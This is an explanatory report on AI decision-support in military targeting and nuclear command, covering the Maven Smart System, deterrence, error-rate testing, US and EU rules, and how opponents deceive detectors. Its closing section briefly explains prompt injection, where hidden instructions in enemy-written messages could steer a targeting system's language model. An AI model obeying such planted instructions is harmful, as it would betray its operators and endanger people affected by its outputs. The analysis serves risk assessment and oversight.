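# AI in military decision-making and nuclear deterrence

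## How AI enters military and nuclear decisions

AI in military decision-making is the use of machine learning and related software to help commanders and their staffs understand a situation and choose what to do. Autonomous weapons are different because they select and attack targets without a further human command. AI for decision-making usually takes the form of decision-support systems, which analyse information and offer assessments, ranked targets or courses of action to a person who decides. Some recognise patterns, such as a vehicle in a satellite photograph or the heat of a rocket engine. Newer ones may also contain a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft analysis in ordinary language. The United States used such tools on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran, and nuclear powers are considering AI for detecting missile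 attacks and for planning. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how such a system would be used in a hypothetical strike. Intelligence analysts instruct the software to find and rank targets in their area of operations. In a process called data fusion, the software then combines intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images that reveal concealed vehicles at one site, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. Each signal would be weak evidence alone, but together they make a case for a target, provided they really concern the same vehicles, and the software makes that match.

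The analysts get back a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, the sources behind it and an estimate of collateral damage, the likely harm to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. Before anyone has chosen a target, the order of the list already influences which ones the analysts will examine first and which they may never get to.

A targeting analyst now picks a high-priority entry and asks for ways to strike it. The software pairs the available aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions and looks for the combination that puts civilians and friendly forces at the least risk. New intelligence then shows that the target is preparing to move, so the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in position. The software produces a revised option, flags that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and recalculates the collateral damage.

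In the last step, the targeting officer, the commander who can authorise the strike and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians, and the commander approves or refuses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude from their example that a human formally authorises the use of force, but only after the software has settled which target is considered, which weapons are options and what estimate of civilian harm is used. How much the approval is worth depends on whether anyone in the room can check these things before the target escapes.

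### The Maven Smart System

The best-known real system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 to speed up the detection of objects in surveillance data (Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). The government now owns the platform, and Palantir, a US software company, develops it. It combines and analyses intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds for commanders and analysts (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that it reportedly includes Claude, Anthropic's large language model.

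Maven's use has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). About 50,000 people were using it by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, meaning a formally established acquisition program, by the end of the fiscal year. On 1 October the Marine Corps, which had licensed Maven only to selected commands on a single classified network, opened it to all its commands, including the reserves.

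Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the platform now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

Officials say that Maven helped them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign in Iran, or roughly one every three minutes. Stanley has since cited 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. Both figures come from the department and count strikes, so they don't show how many of the targets the software found or how many the analysts identified correctly. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that a US strike in the same war hit an elementary school in Minab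 and killed more than 150 people.

Other armed forces have comparable tools. Israel has used systems named Gospel and Lavender to process battlefield data and identify possible targets, and Ukraine's Delta platform merges drone footage with other signals into a shared map, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Armed forces also use general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI says roughly 3 million people are on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, according to The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. Since an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies have used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to refer to the same technology, according to Executive Gov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*.

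### Deterrence, second strike and escalation

Nuclear forces serve a different purpose from the forces that Maven mostly serves, since their owners hope never to fire them. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack because the expected harm to it exceeds the gain. A state can do this by threatening retaliation (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack likely to fail, for instance with missile defences (deterrence by denial). In a crude model of punishment, an attacker who hopes to gain G, and who thinks that retaliation causing harm C will follow with probability p, holds back as long as p × C is greater than G. In a nuclear war C is enormous, so much of the argument about deterrence concerns p. Deterrence also depends on what the opponent expects if it holds back, since a government that believes it will be hit regardless has little reason for restraint.

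Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It keeps retaliation likely even when an attacker moves first and targets the other side's weapons. States secure it chiefly by hiding some of their weapons on submarines and mobile land-based launchers. A state that doubts its second strike may instead plan to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land. Its leaders may then have only minutes to decide, whereas in other crises they might have days or weeks (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

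Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including threats. Governments sometimes escalate on purpose to show resolve, but they can also escalate by accident because one side misreads the other. Such misreading is easier when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) calls this the entanglement problem. Suppose one side disables a satellite to blind an opponent's conventional forces. If the satellite also detects missile launches, the opponent may mistake its loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

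### Nuclear command and its five functions

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order, and these two demands are in tension. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has to satisfy both. It is made up of the sensors, links, people and procedures by which a state detects attack and directs its nuclear forces. In the United States, by some estimates, it consists of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. US doctrine divides its work into five functions, and AI's role differs in each. (Shanahan assigns the functions to "NC2", the exercise of authority, and keeps "NC3" for the means of carrying them out; Saltini and colleagues list them under NC3.)

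Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. Few people object to the software already used for this work, which tracks the readiness of units without anyone having to poll them and uses machine learning to predict equipment failures from past records.

Nuclear planning means drawing up and revising plans for using nuclear weapons. Older software calculates trajectories and launch schedules from fixed flight profiles. Based on official documents and speeches, Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools that keep generating strike options and reordering them as intelligence comes in. The process would resemble the earlier hypothetical strike, but with nuclear weapons. The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of this exists.

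Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information about forces, possible targets and world events. It includes early warning, the use of satellites and radars to detect and assess a possible missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground-based radars later track the object using reflected radio waves. The system raises an alert when the data cross preset thresholds. The US design requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems for an alert, and people at the command centres then review the data. Because satellites and radars detect different signals, whatever causes a false reading in one will not necessarily cause one in the other.

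Hays traces automation in early warning to SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network that processed radar data on large computers, and to satellites that automatically recognised missile plumes by the 1970s. Today's warning software mostly follows explicit rules, though NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, has a tool called Pathfinder that fuses data from more than 300 sensors. Agahi describes how human operators still interpret the incoming data.

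More AI tools for missile warning are in development. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for software to combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports into alerts about space and missile threats, each with a confidence score. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The alerts should suit workflows with an analyst in the loop, workflows that a person only supervises, and fully automated workflows. The project is not specifically nuclear,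 but the automated option goes further than anything the Pentagon has said about nuclear warning.

Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that come before any use of nuclear weapons. Software in the command centres already lays out options and their consequences for leaders who are short of time. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also ruled out letting it make the decision, and said the United States would keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before anyone carries it out. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on a similar position in November 2024.

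Force direction carries out a decision to use weapons, stop using them, or disable them. Once a person with authority has decided, software can compose the authenticated order. The order then travels by several routes, including relay aircraft in case the ground stations are gone and very-low-frequency radio for submerged submarines. Hays sees a role for AI in rerouting messages around jamming or cyberattack. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human actions.

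### How far nuclear adoption has gone

In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

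Published accounts seem to contradict each other on how far AI has already entered nuclear systems. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Mishra and Reiner wrote in the same month that AI had been integral to nuclear systems for decades. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based warning software and other narrow tools as AI, while Shanahan is concerned with modern machine learning and language models inside the formal nuclear system. Pathfinder complicates this explanation because Mishra and Reiner present it as machine learning that already contributes to the warning picture.

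Shanahan worries more about AI in intelligence and surveillance systems outside NC3. These systems also shape what a president's advisers believe about an adversary, and the advisers may not know that AI produced some of the information. He thought AI was almost certain to influence nuclear decisions in this indirect way. Maven's user base has at least doubled since January 2026, so this indirect influence is probably growing much faster than AI use within NC3. Other countries are harder to judge. Saltini and colleagues note that China could adopt new technology more quickly than Russia or the United States because its system is simpler and it has less Cold War hardware to retrofit.

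### The case for using it

The simplest argument for using AI is the volume of material to read. Defense officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people an eight-hour day, so without software most of it would go unread, including some that matters. The Defense Innovation Unit hopes that automated comparison across sources will reveal links that analysts miss.

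The second argument is accuracy, which may be the stronger one for early warning. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect odd readings that indicate a faulty sensor. This would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. In conventional war, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually spare civilians by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis in which misidentification accounted for about half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan. His point about human error is fair, but it supports using a particular system only if someone has measured that system's errors under the same conditions.

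Militaries also use AI for speed, because a target may move, a missile is in the air for minutes, and an opponent may have AI as well. Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use AI to speed up their targeting and so shorten the time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. On this view, faster analysis recovers some of the lost time, and a president who learns of a launch a minute sooner has a minute more to think. Commanders decide whether to use the time that way, and in Iran the achievement officials advertised was the number of targets struck.

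## Why command decisions count as a high-risk use

The risk of using software depends more on the task than on the software. A supply officer can use a language model to tidy up an email, and a targeting cell can use the same model to help rank sites for an air strike. The model might make mistakes equally often in both tasks, but a mistake in ranking sites can kill people, and the cell may never discover it.

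### What an error costs and who finds out

Command decisions count as a high-risk use partly because a mistaken strike cannot be undone. A bank's fraud filter also makes fast judgements from patchy evidence, but the bank can release a payment it wrongly blocked or refund a theft it missed. Between nuclear powers, the damage from a mistaken strike may also spread before anyone can explain, because the opponent reacts to the explosion first. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, says an invented legal citation is a nuisance in business but the same kind of error is lethal in a theatre of operations.

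A fraud filter has less than a second to decide, far less than any commander, but it has a safe default: it can block the payment and let the customer ring up. A commander who waits may lose the target or, in a missile attack, the forces on the ground. In *AI in military decision-making*, Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, warns that AI could speed up a crisis until leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. She cites no case of this, but the mechanism is plausible where a state already plans to launch on warning and has only minutes to decide.

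Developers of AI for command decisions have few real cases to train on. No state has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, and wars between major powers are few and unlike one another. Developers have to rely on exercises, peacetime data and earlier wars, whereas banks see fraud every day and can train their models on plenty of examples. Garcia expects a system trained mainly on one environment, or on one adversary's equipment, to fail badly when it encounters something new.

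Some military questions have a definite answer, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher or a bus. Others have no answer that everyone would accept. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, and two competent lawyers can disagree about the same strike. Whether moving bombers forward will deter opponents or frighten them into attacking first depends on what they believe, so nobody can label the move "correct" in a set of training examples. Developers may instead score a system on something they can measure, such as agreement with existing doctrine. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that a system trained this way may do poorly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

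Military errors are also harder to count than a bank's. A bank's customers dispute charges within weeks, so its count of errors is fairly complete. After a strike in enemy territory, the attacker often has only overhead images, which show that a building fell but much less about who was inside. The strike on the school in Minab became known because it killed so many children. Had the building been a disused warehouse, the strike might have been recorded as a success. Known errors are therefore probably an undercount, and a model retrained on its apparent successes would learn to repeat some of its mistakes. Advice about deterrence may get no feedback at all, because if the opponent does not attack, the advice may have worked or the opponent may never have planned to attack.

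Command decisions stand out because so many of these difficulties occur together. Medicine and aviation share some of them, since software in hospitals and cockpits can also kill people quickly. But doctors can run trials on thousands of patients, and investigators can usually recover an airliner's wreckage.

### A small error rate across many targets

US forces reportedly used Claude to help organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the targets on such a day are wrong. The expected number of wrong targets is the number of targets multiplied by the error rate:

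1,000 × 0.01 = 10

A system that is right 99 times in 100 would be accurate enough for many office tasks, but on a day with 1,000 strikes it would send ten to the wrong place. Over the 13,000 targets that the Pentagon claims for the 38-day campaign, it would get 130 wrong. The error rate would have to be below 1 in 13,000 to expect fewer than one wrong target overall.

Whether AI reduces civilian harm depends on how it changes the number of strikes as well as how accurately it identifies targets. Imagine a staff without AI that strikes 200 targets a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is four. Software that halves the error rate and lets the staff strike 1,000 targets daily would produce ten errors a day. If the list of targets is fixed, the software still reduces errors, because the slower staff would have struck the same 1,000 targets in five days and got 20 wrong. But that comparison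 is wrong if a faster process leads commanders to strike things they would otherwise have left alone. The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, anticipates that AI will "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

How would anyone show that the error rate is really as low as 1%, or 0.1%? Suppose a system fails with probability p each time testers try it, and that the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run would be a surprise, and testers can reject p as too high. They find the boundary by solving

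(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n trials without failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without failure, or about 4,700 in total if one trial fails. Even then, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 allows an average of nearly one wrong target on a day with 1,000 strikes.

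Testing a system that recognises vehicles in photographs is laborious but possible. Testers can collect 3,000 images whose contents they know from another source. The images have to be independent, because 3,000 frames from one drone flight are closer to a single trial, and they have to resemble those the system will process in use.

Nobody has such a record for nuclear crises. Even by a generous count, there have been only dozens of crises between nuclear-armed states since 1945, and at one a year, 3,000 trials would take 3,000 years. Those crises involved different leaders and weapons, so they were hardly repeated trials of one thing, and their peaceful endings do not show which advice was good. A research team could run 3,000 simulated crises fairly quickly, but the rule of three would then limit the failure rate only in the simulation, and every run would share the designers' assumptions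 about how the opponent thinks and what counts as failure. Simulations are better for finding faults, since one alarming result can be enough to justify a closer look.

Developers can properly test some parts of a nuclear system. Satellites observe test launches and space launches, so developers can measure how reliably software recognises a rocket plume. Even an accurate detector's alarms may mostly be false, though, because real attacks are so rare. Nobody can use these launches to measure the quality of the advice that follows a detection.

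People have no such record either, since no president has practised on 3,000 nuclear crises. The arithmetic therefore can't show that software would advise a president worse than his staff would, but it does rule out a measured failure rate as a reason for trusting the software.

The 3,000 trials test one version of the model. New training, new instructions or a new data feed can alter its answers in ways that nobody can predict from the change itself, so testers have to start again unless they can show that the old results still hold. If each trial takes an expert an hour to judge, five experts working 40-hour weeks would need 15 weeks for 3,000 trials, and by then the supplier may have released another model.

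US government policy encourages agencies to replace AI models frequently. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. He set the same deadline for standard methods of testing AI for national security. Whether testing can keep up with buying will depend on how much of the testing agencies repeat for each new model.

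### How official rules classify the use

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI by use, and its high-risk category includes software for screening job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams and assisting judges. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, design for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A program that ranks applicants for a desk job in a European defence ministry would probably count as high-risk, but the Act does not cover one that ranks targets for the same country's air force.

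EU legislators said they excluded military AI from the AI Act because national security belongs to the member states and public international law is the better framework for AI used with lethal force. The exclusion does not mean they thought military AI was safe. International law still has no rules for military AI as detailed as the Act's. Garcia reports that there is no universally accepted risk framework for military AI, and that states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet settled how the laws of war apply to decision-support systems.

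In October 2024, the Biden administration published National Security Memorandum 25 together with a framework for governing AI in national security. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the framework prohibited certain uses and set out concrete steps for protecting rights. Two of its prohibitions dealt directly with advice to commanders. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. They also could not remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing," the second rule covered the analysis behind a launch order as well as the order itself.

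That framework has almost certainly lapsed. Trump's June memorandum rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It did not name the framework, but the framework was the guidance published alongside NSM-25 in 2024, and it is hard to see what else the phrase would refer to. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

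The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It has no category for high-risk military uses, which Trump left to a governance policy due by 3 September. That policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A ranked target list would count as high-impact if the new policy adopts this test. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders may see only part of the policy.

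The Pentagon's best-known rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase still lacks a clear definition. The directive also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests.

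The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. A drone that chooses its own targets has to meet the directive's requirements, while software that proposes 1,000 targets for crews to bomb does not, because it is not part of a weapon. Commanders who use the software still have to obey the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement, so a careless strike can be unlawful even if software proposed the target. But the directive does not require anyone to test the software before commanders rely on it. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that begins with a targeting recommendation (Gallego, 2026). Trump's memorandum, which ordered the update within 90 days, allows the new version to cover decision support but does not require this.

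Congress has already required a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The requirement is in Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The team must set levels of assessment according to the risk of the final use, which is the right principle because the same model can serve both an office and a targeting cell. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess every "major" AI system with it.

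To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and support either military operations or ordinary departmental functions. It must also affect an information system that the department rates as high-impact for security, or one whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies. A planning tool used by 60 people at Strategic Command would not, even if its output went into nuclear strike options. A widely used personnel system might. The section also sets no consequence for a system that performs badly in its assessment, and many of the models that US forces used in Iran may be out of service before the assessments are complete.

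### Whether advice is a low-risk use

The argument behind the gap in Directive 3000.09 sounds reasonable. Software that only advises cannot fire a weapon, and a person reads its recommendation, can refuse it and answers for the result. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The software's mistakes harm nobody if the person catches them.

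The protection human review gives depends on how many of the software's mistakes the reviewers catch. If the software is wrong on 10 of 1,000 targets, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors leave one wrong target, while reviewers who catch 20% leave eight. Calling the software low-risk because it only advises assumes that reviewers catch most of its errors, which would have to be measured under realistic conditions.

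Limited time for human review is part of the risk. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets a day would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A large force could assign that many people if its commanders thought it worthwhile. But extra time helps little if the reviewers check each recommendation against the same combined data that produced it. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendations, even when they can check them.

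Some errors never reach a reviewer. An analyst can strike a bad target off the list, but he can't restore a warning that the software filtered out as noise or choose a cautious option that it never drafted. For these omissions, c is close to zero unless someone is doing the same work separately.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many planners with different expertise. Software may take the same factors into account, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer. An officer who approves the software's plan may therefore have to do the checking that many planners used to share. This does not prove that the older process made fewer mistakes, since groups of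 planners miss things too.

The advisory role may also be temporary. The April targeting doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes AI-initiated action as a future practice. But if the Pentagon exempts a system from testing because the system only advises, officials will have little evidence when deciding whether to let it do more.

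Many advisory programs pose little risk. If a program predicts which lorry needs a new gearbox, a wrong prediction means the loss of a lorry. EU legislators therefore exempted systems in listed areas from the high-risk category if, among other things, they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The House Armed Services Committee uses nearly the same words in its draft of the 2027 defence act, which would extend Pentagon policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. This test easily distinguishes software that predicts gearbox failures from software that lists targets, but it is harder to apply to a program that summarises intercepted messages. If a summary given to a president's advisers wrongly indicates that an opponent is mobilising, it may influence the decision more than any target list, even if it never mentions a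 target.

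## How an opponent changes the problem

The rule of three is valid only if the cases in use resemble those in the test, and an opponent in war tries to make them different. It can choose where to park its missile launchers, how they look from above and which night to move them, and it will choose whatever the software handles worst.

### Average error and worst-case error

Take a detector f that receives an input x, such as a satellite image, and gives an answer f(x). The right answer is y. Let L(f(x), y) be 1 if the detector is wrong and 0 if it is right. Testers draw examples from a distribution D, a fixed mix of places, weather and vehicle types, and measure the average error:

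average error = E_D [ L(f(x), y) ]

E_D stands for the average over many examples from D. An opponent has its own set S of mixes that it can bring about, and it picks the mix Q in S that hurts the detector most:

worst-case error = max over Q in S of E_Q [ L(f(x), y) ]

If the opponent can also leave things as they are, D is one of the mixes in S, so the worst-case error is at least as large as the average error. The difference depends on the opponent's capabilities and resources.

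Suppose a detector finds 98% of missile launchers on open ground (condition A) and 68% of those under trees (condition B). Open ground makes up 90% of the test set and woodland 10%, so the detector's overall score is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.68 = 0.95

Suppose a supplier correctly claims that its model detects 95% of missile launchers across a certain mix of open ground and woodland. If the opponent moves every launcher under trees, the detection rate falls to 68%, and the same model misses 32 launchers out of 100 instead of 5. The 95% rate applied to the original mix of terrain, which the opponent had no reason to keep.

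Average scores can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong detector. A competing detector might find 90% of launchers in the open and 88% under trees. It would score 89.8% on the same test set, so a buyer who compares overall scores would choose the 95% detector. But if the opponent puts a share q of its launchers under trees, the 95% detector finds 0.98 − 0.30q of all its launchers and the competitor finds 0.90 − 0.02q. The competitor is better whenever q is above 0.08/0.28, or about 29%.

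Some weaknesses are too rare in the test set to noticeably lower a detector's score. If fog makes up 0.1% of the images and the detector fails completely in fog, its overall score drops by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but an opponent that moves only in fog can avoid detection. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine Corps thesis on deceiving AI, notes that the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has called this kind of machine learning "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

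The opponent still has to find the weak condition, perhaps by guessing or by noticing which of its vehicles draw fire. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the Army Cyber Institute call this kind of probing reverse engineering in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, and add that an enemy could also capture a drone with the software on board. Hiding can also slow the enemy's launchers, since one deep in a wood may need longer to reach a firing position, so a detector can hamper an enemy even when it finds fewer of them. The worst case is therefore a limit, and the result against an opponent with partial knowledge will usually fall between 68% and 95%.

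### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It often happens without any enemy action, because seasons change and armies go to new places. Most work on making military AI robust has dealt with these natural shifts, according to the web page of DARPA's SABER programme, which studies deliberate attacks instead.

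The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. In tests, analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment Army unit, identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60% of the time, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Military Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A press report on the news syndication site Nordot gives the low figure as 30%, for identifying a tank in snow. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes the setting, in which soldiers of the corps at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020 checked satellite images where the software had just picked out a decommissioned tank.

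On those figures, Maven would miss or misname 40 of every 100 objects, compared with 16 for analysts. But neither Military Times nor the DeepLearning.AI summary gives the test dates, the number of images, or how often the software marked a harmless object as a target. Both also omit the analysts' score in the same snow, which a fair comparison would need because analysts presumably do worse in snow too.

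The 60% figure is also old. Every 90 days the corps compares its algorithms' answers with its analysts' judgement and adjusts the algorithms. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, said they had improved each time, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Maven is probably better than 60% today, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an earlier figure of about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into the first combat trials. The two figures cover different objects and images, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse.

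Much of the variation comes from training data. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, Maven's data emphasised deserts and its success rate dropped elsewhere. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the Pentagon kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine. Manson told The Wire China that Maven has since moved from the desert to the South China Sea, where the background and many of the targets are different.

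The software's confidence score may not reveal a shift in conditions. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 while rating its confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. A model computes its confidence from patterns it learned in training, so the score can stay high even when a scene is unlike anything in the training data.

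An opponent can deliberately make automatic targeting less effective. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting gets less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is an estimate, not a measured rate, but he had no commercial reason to understate it. He thinks automatic targeting works well in massive offensives, when an army can't hide its vehicles.

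### How war differs from commercial use

Companies that sell ordinary software also have to deal with changing conditions and fraudsters, but an enemy state differs from a fraudster in several ways. A fraudster stops when a trick costs more than it brings in. A state can spend far more on fooling a targeting system than anyone could earn from it, because doing so improves its chance of winning the war. It can also assign its intelligence services to the task for years.

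A state that finds a weakness in an opponent's detector gains most by saving it for the first days of a war. A fraudster who finds a hole in a bank's filter uses it at once, so the bank soon sees the losses and closes the hole. Years of peacetime use without trouble are therefore weak evidence that a military detector will work in wartime, because an opponent may be holding back its most important attacks.

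Data on real combat are scarce, so developers rely on substitutes, some of which an opponent can tamper with. These substitutes include synthetic data, according to *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study by the Atlantic Council think tank with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Pictures of an opponent's present-day forces usually come from its bases, parades and exercises, so they show what it was willing to let satellites photograph.

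In war the enemy can also cut off the data. Kunertova points to GPS jamming and communications blackouts in Ukraine. Jamming can disable the sensor that would have exposed a decoy, or block the link a drone needs to receive a corrected model. Banks also lose network access at times, but criminals seldom cause those outages.

Armies plan deception, train for it and assign officers to carry it out. In Operation Quicksilver, before the Normandy landings, the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead German analysts about where the invasion would come. Starck and his colleagues compare this to feeding false data into a model. Human analysts can also be deceived, so removing the software would not remove the problem.

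Finally, a military has little time to update a model after an enemy adapts. A bank can change its fraud filter overnight, but the 18th Airborne Corps's cycle of testing and adjustment takes 90 days, and the whole US campaign in Iran took 38 by the Pentagon's account. A crash effort would be faster, but someone would first have to collect images of the enemy's new camouflage and label them. At one image a minute, labeling 10,000 images would take one person 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while an enemy needs only a few days to repaint its vehicles.

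### Spam, fraud and prompt injection

Commercial systems also face opponents. Spammers reword their messages to get past filters, and fraudsters try small payments to see what a bank will let through. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that a language model reading it will follow them. Kunertova argues that military AI creates no new kinds of weakness compared with existing cyber risks, and that the difference lies in the consequences.

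She is largely right about the kind of weakness. Prompt injection may even carry over directly, because a targeting system's language model may read messages and social media posts written by the enemy. State hackers also stockpile flaws in commercial software, so holding a method back is not unique to war.

The larger difference is how fast the defender learns. If fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a day with a new trick and 30% succeed, by evening the bank has up to 3,000 bad payments it can use to train a better filter. If an army hides 40 launchers under a new kind of netting one night, the other side gets at most 40 examples, all of which look like empty woodland, and it may not learn of the trick until the launchers fire.

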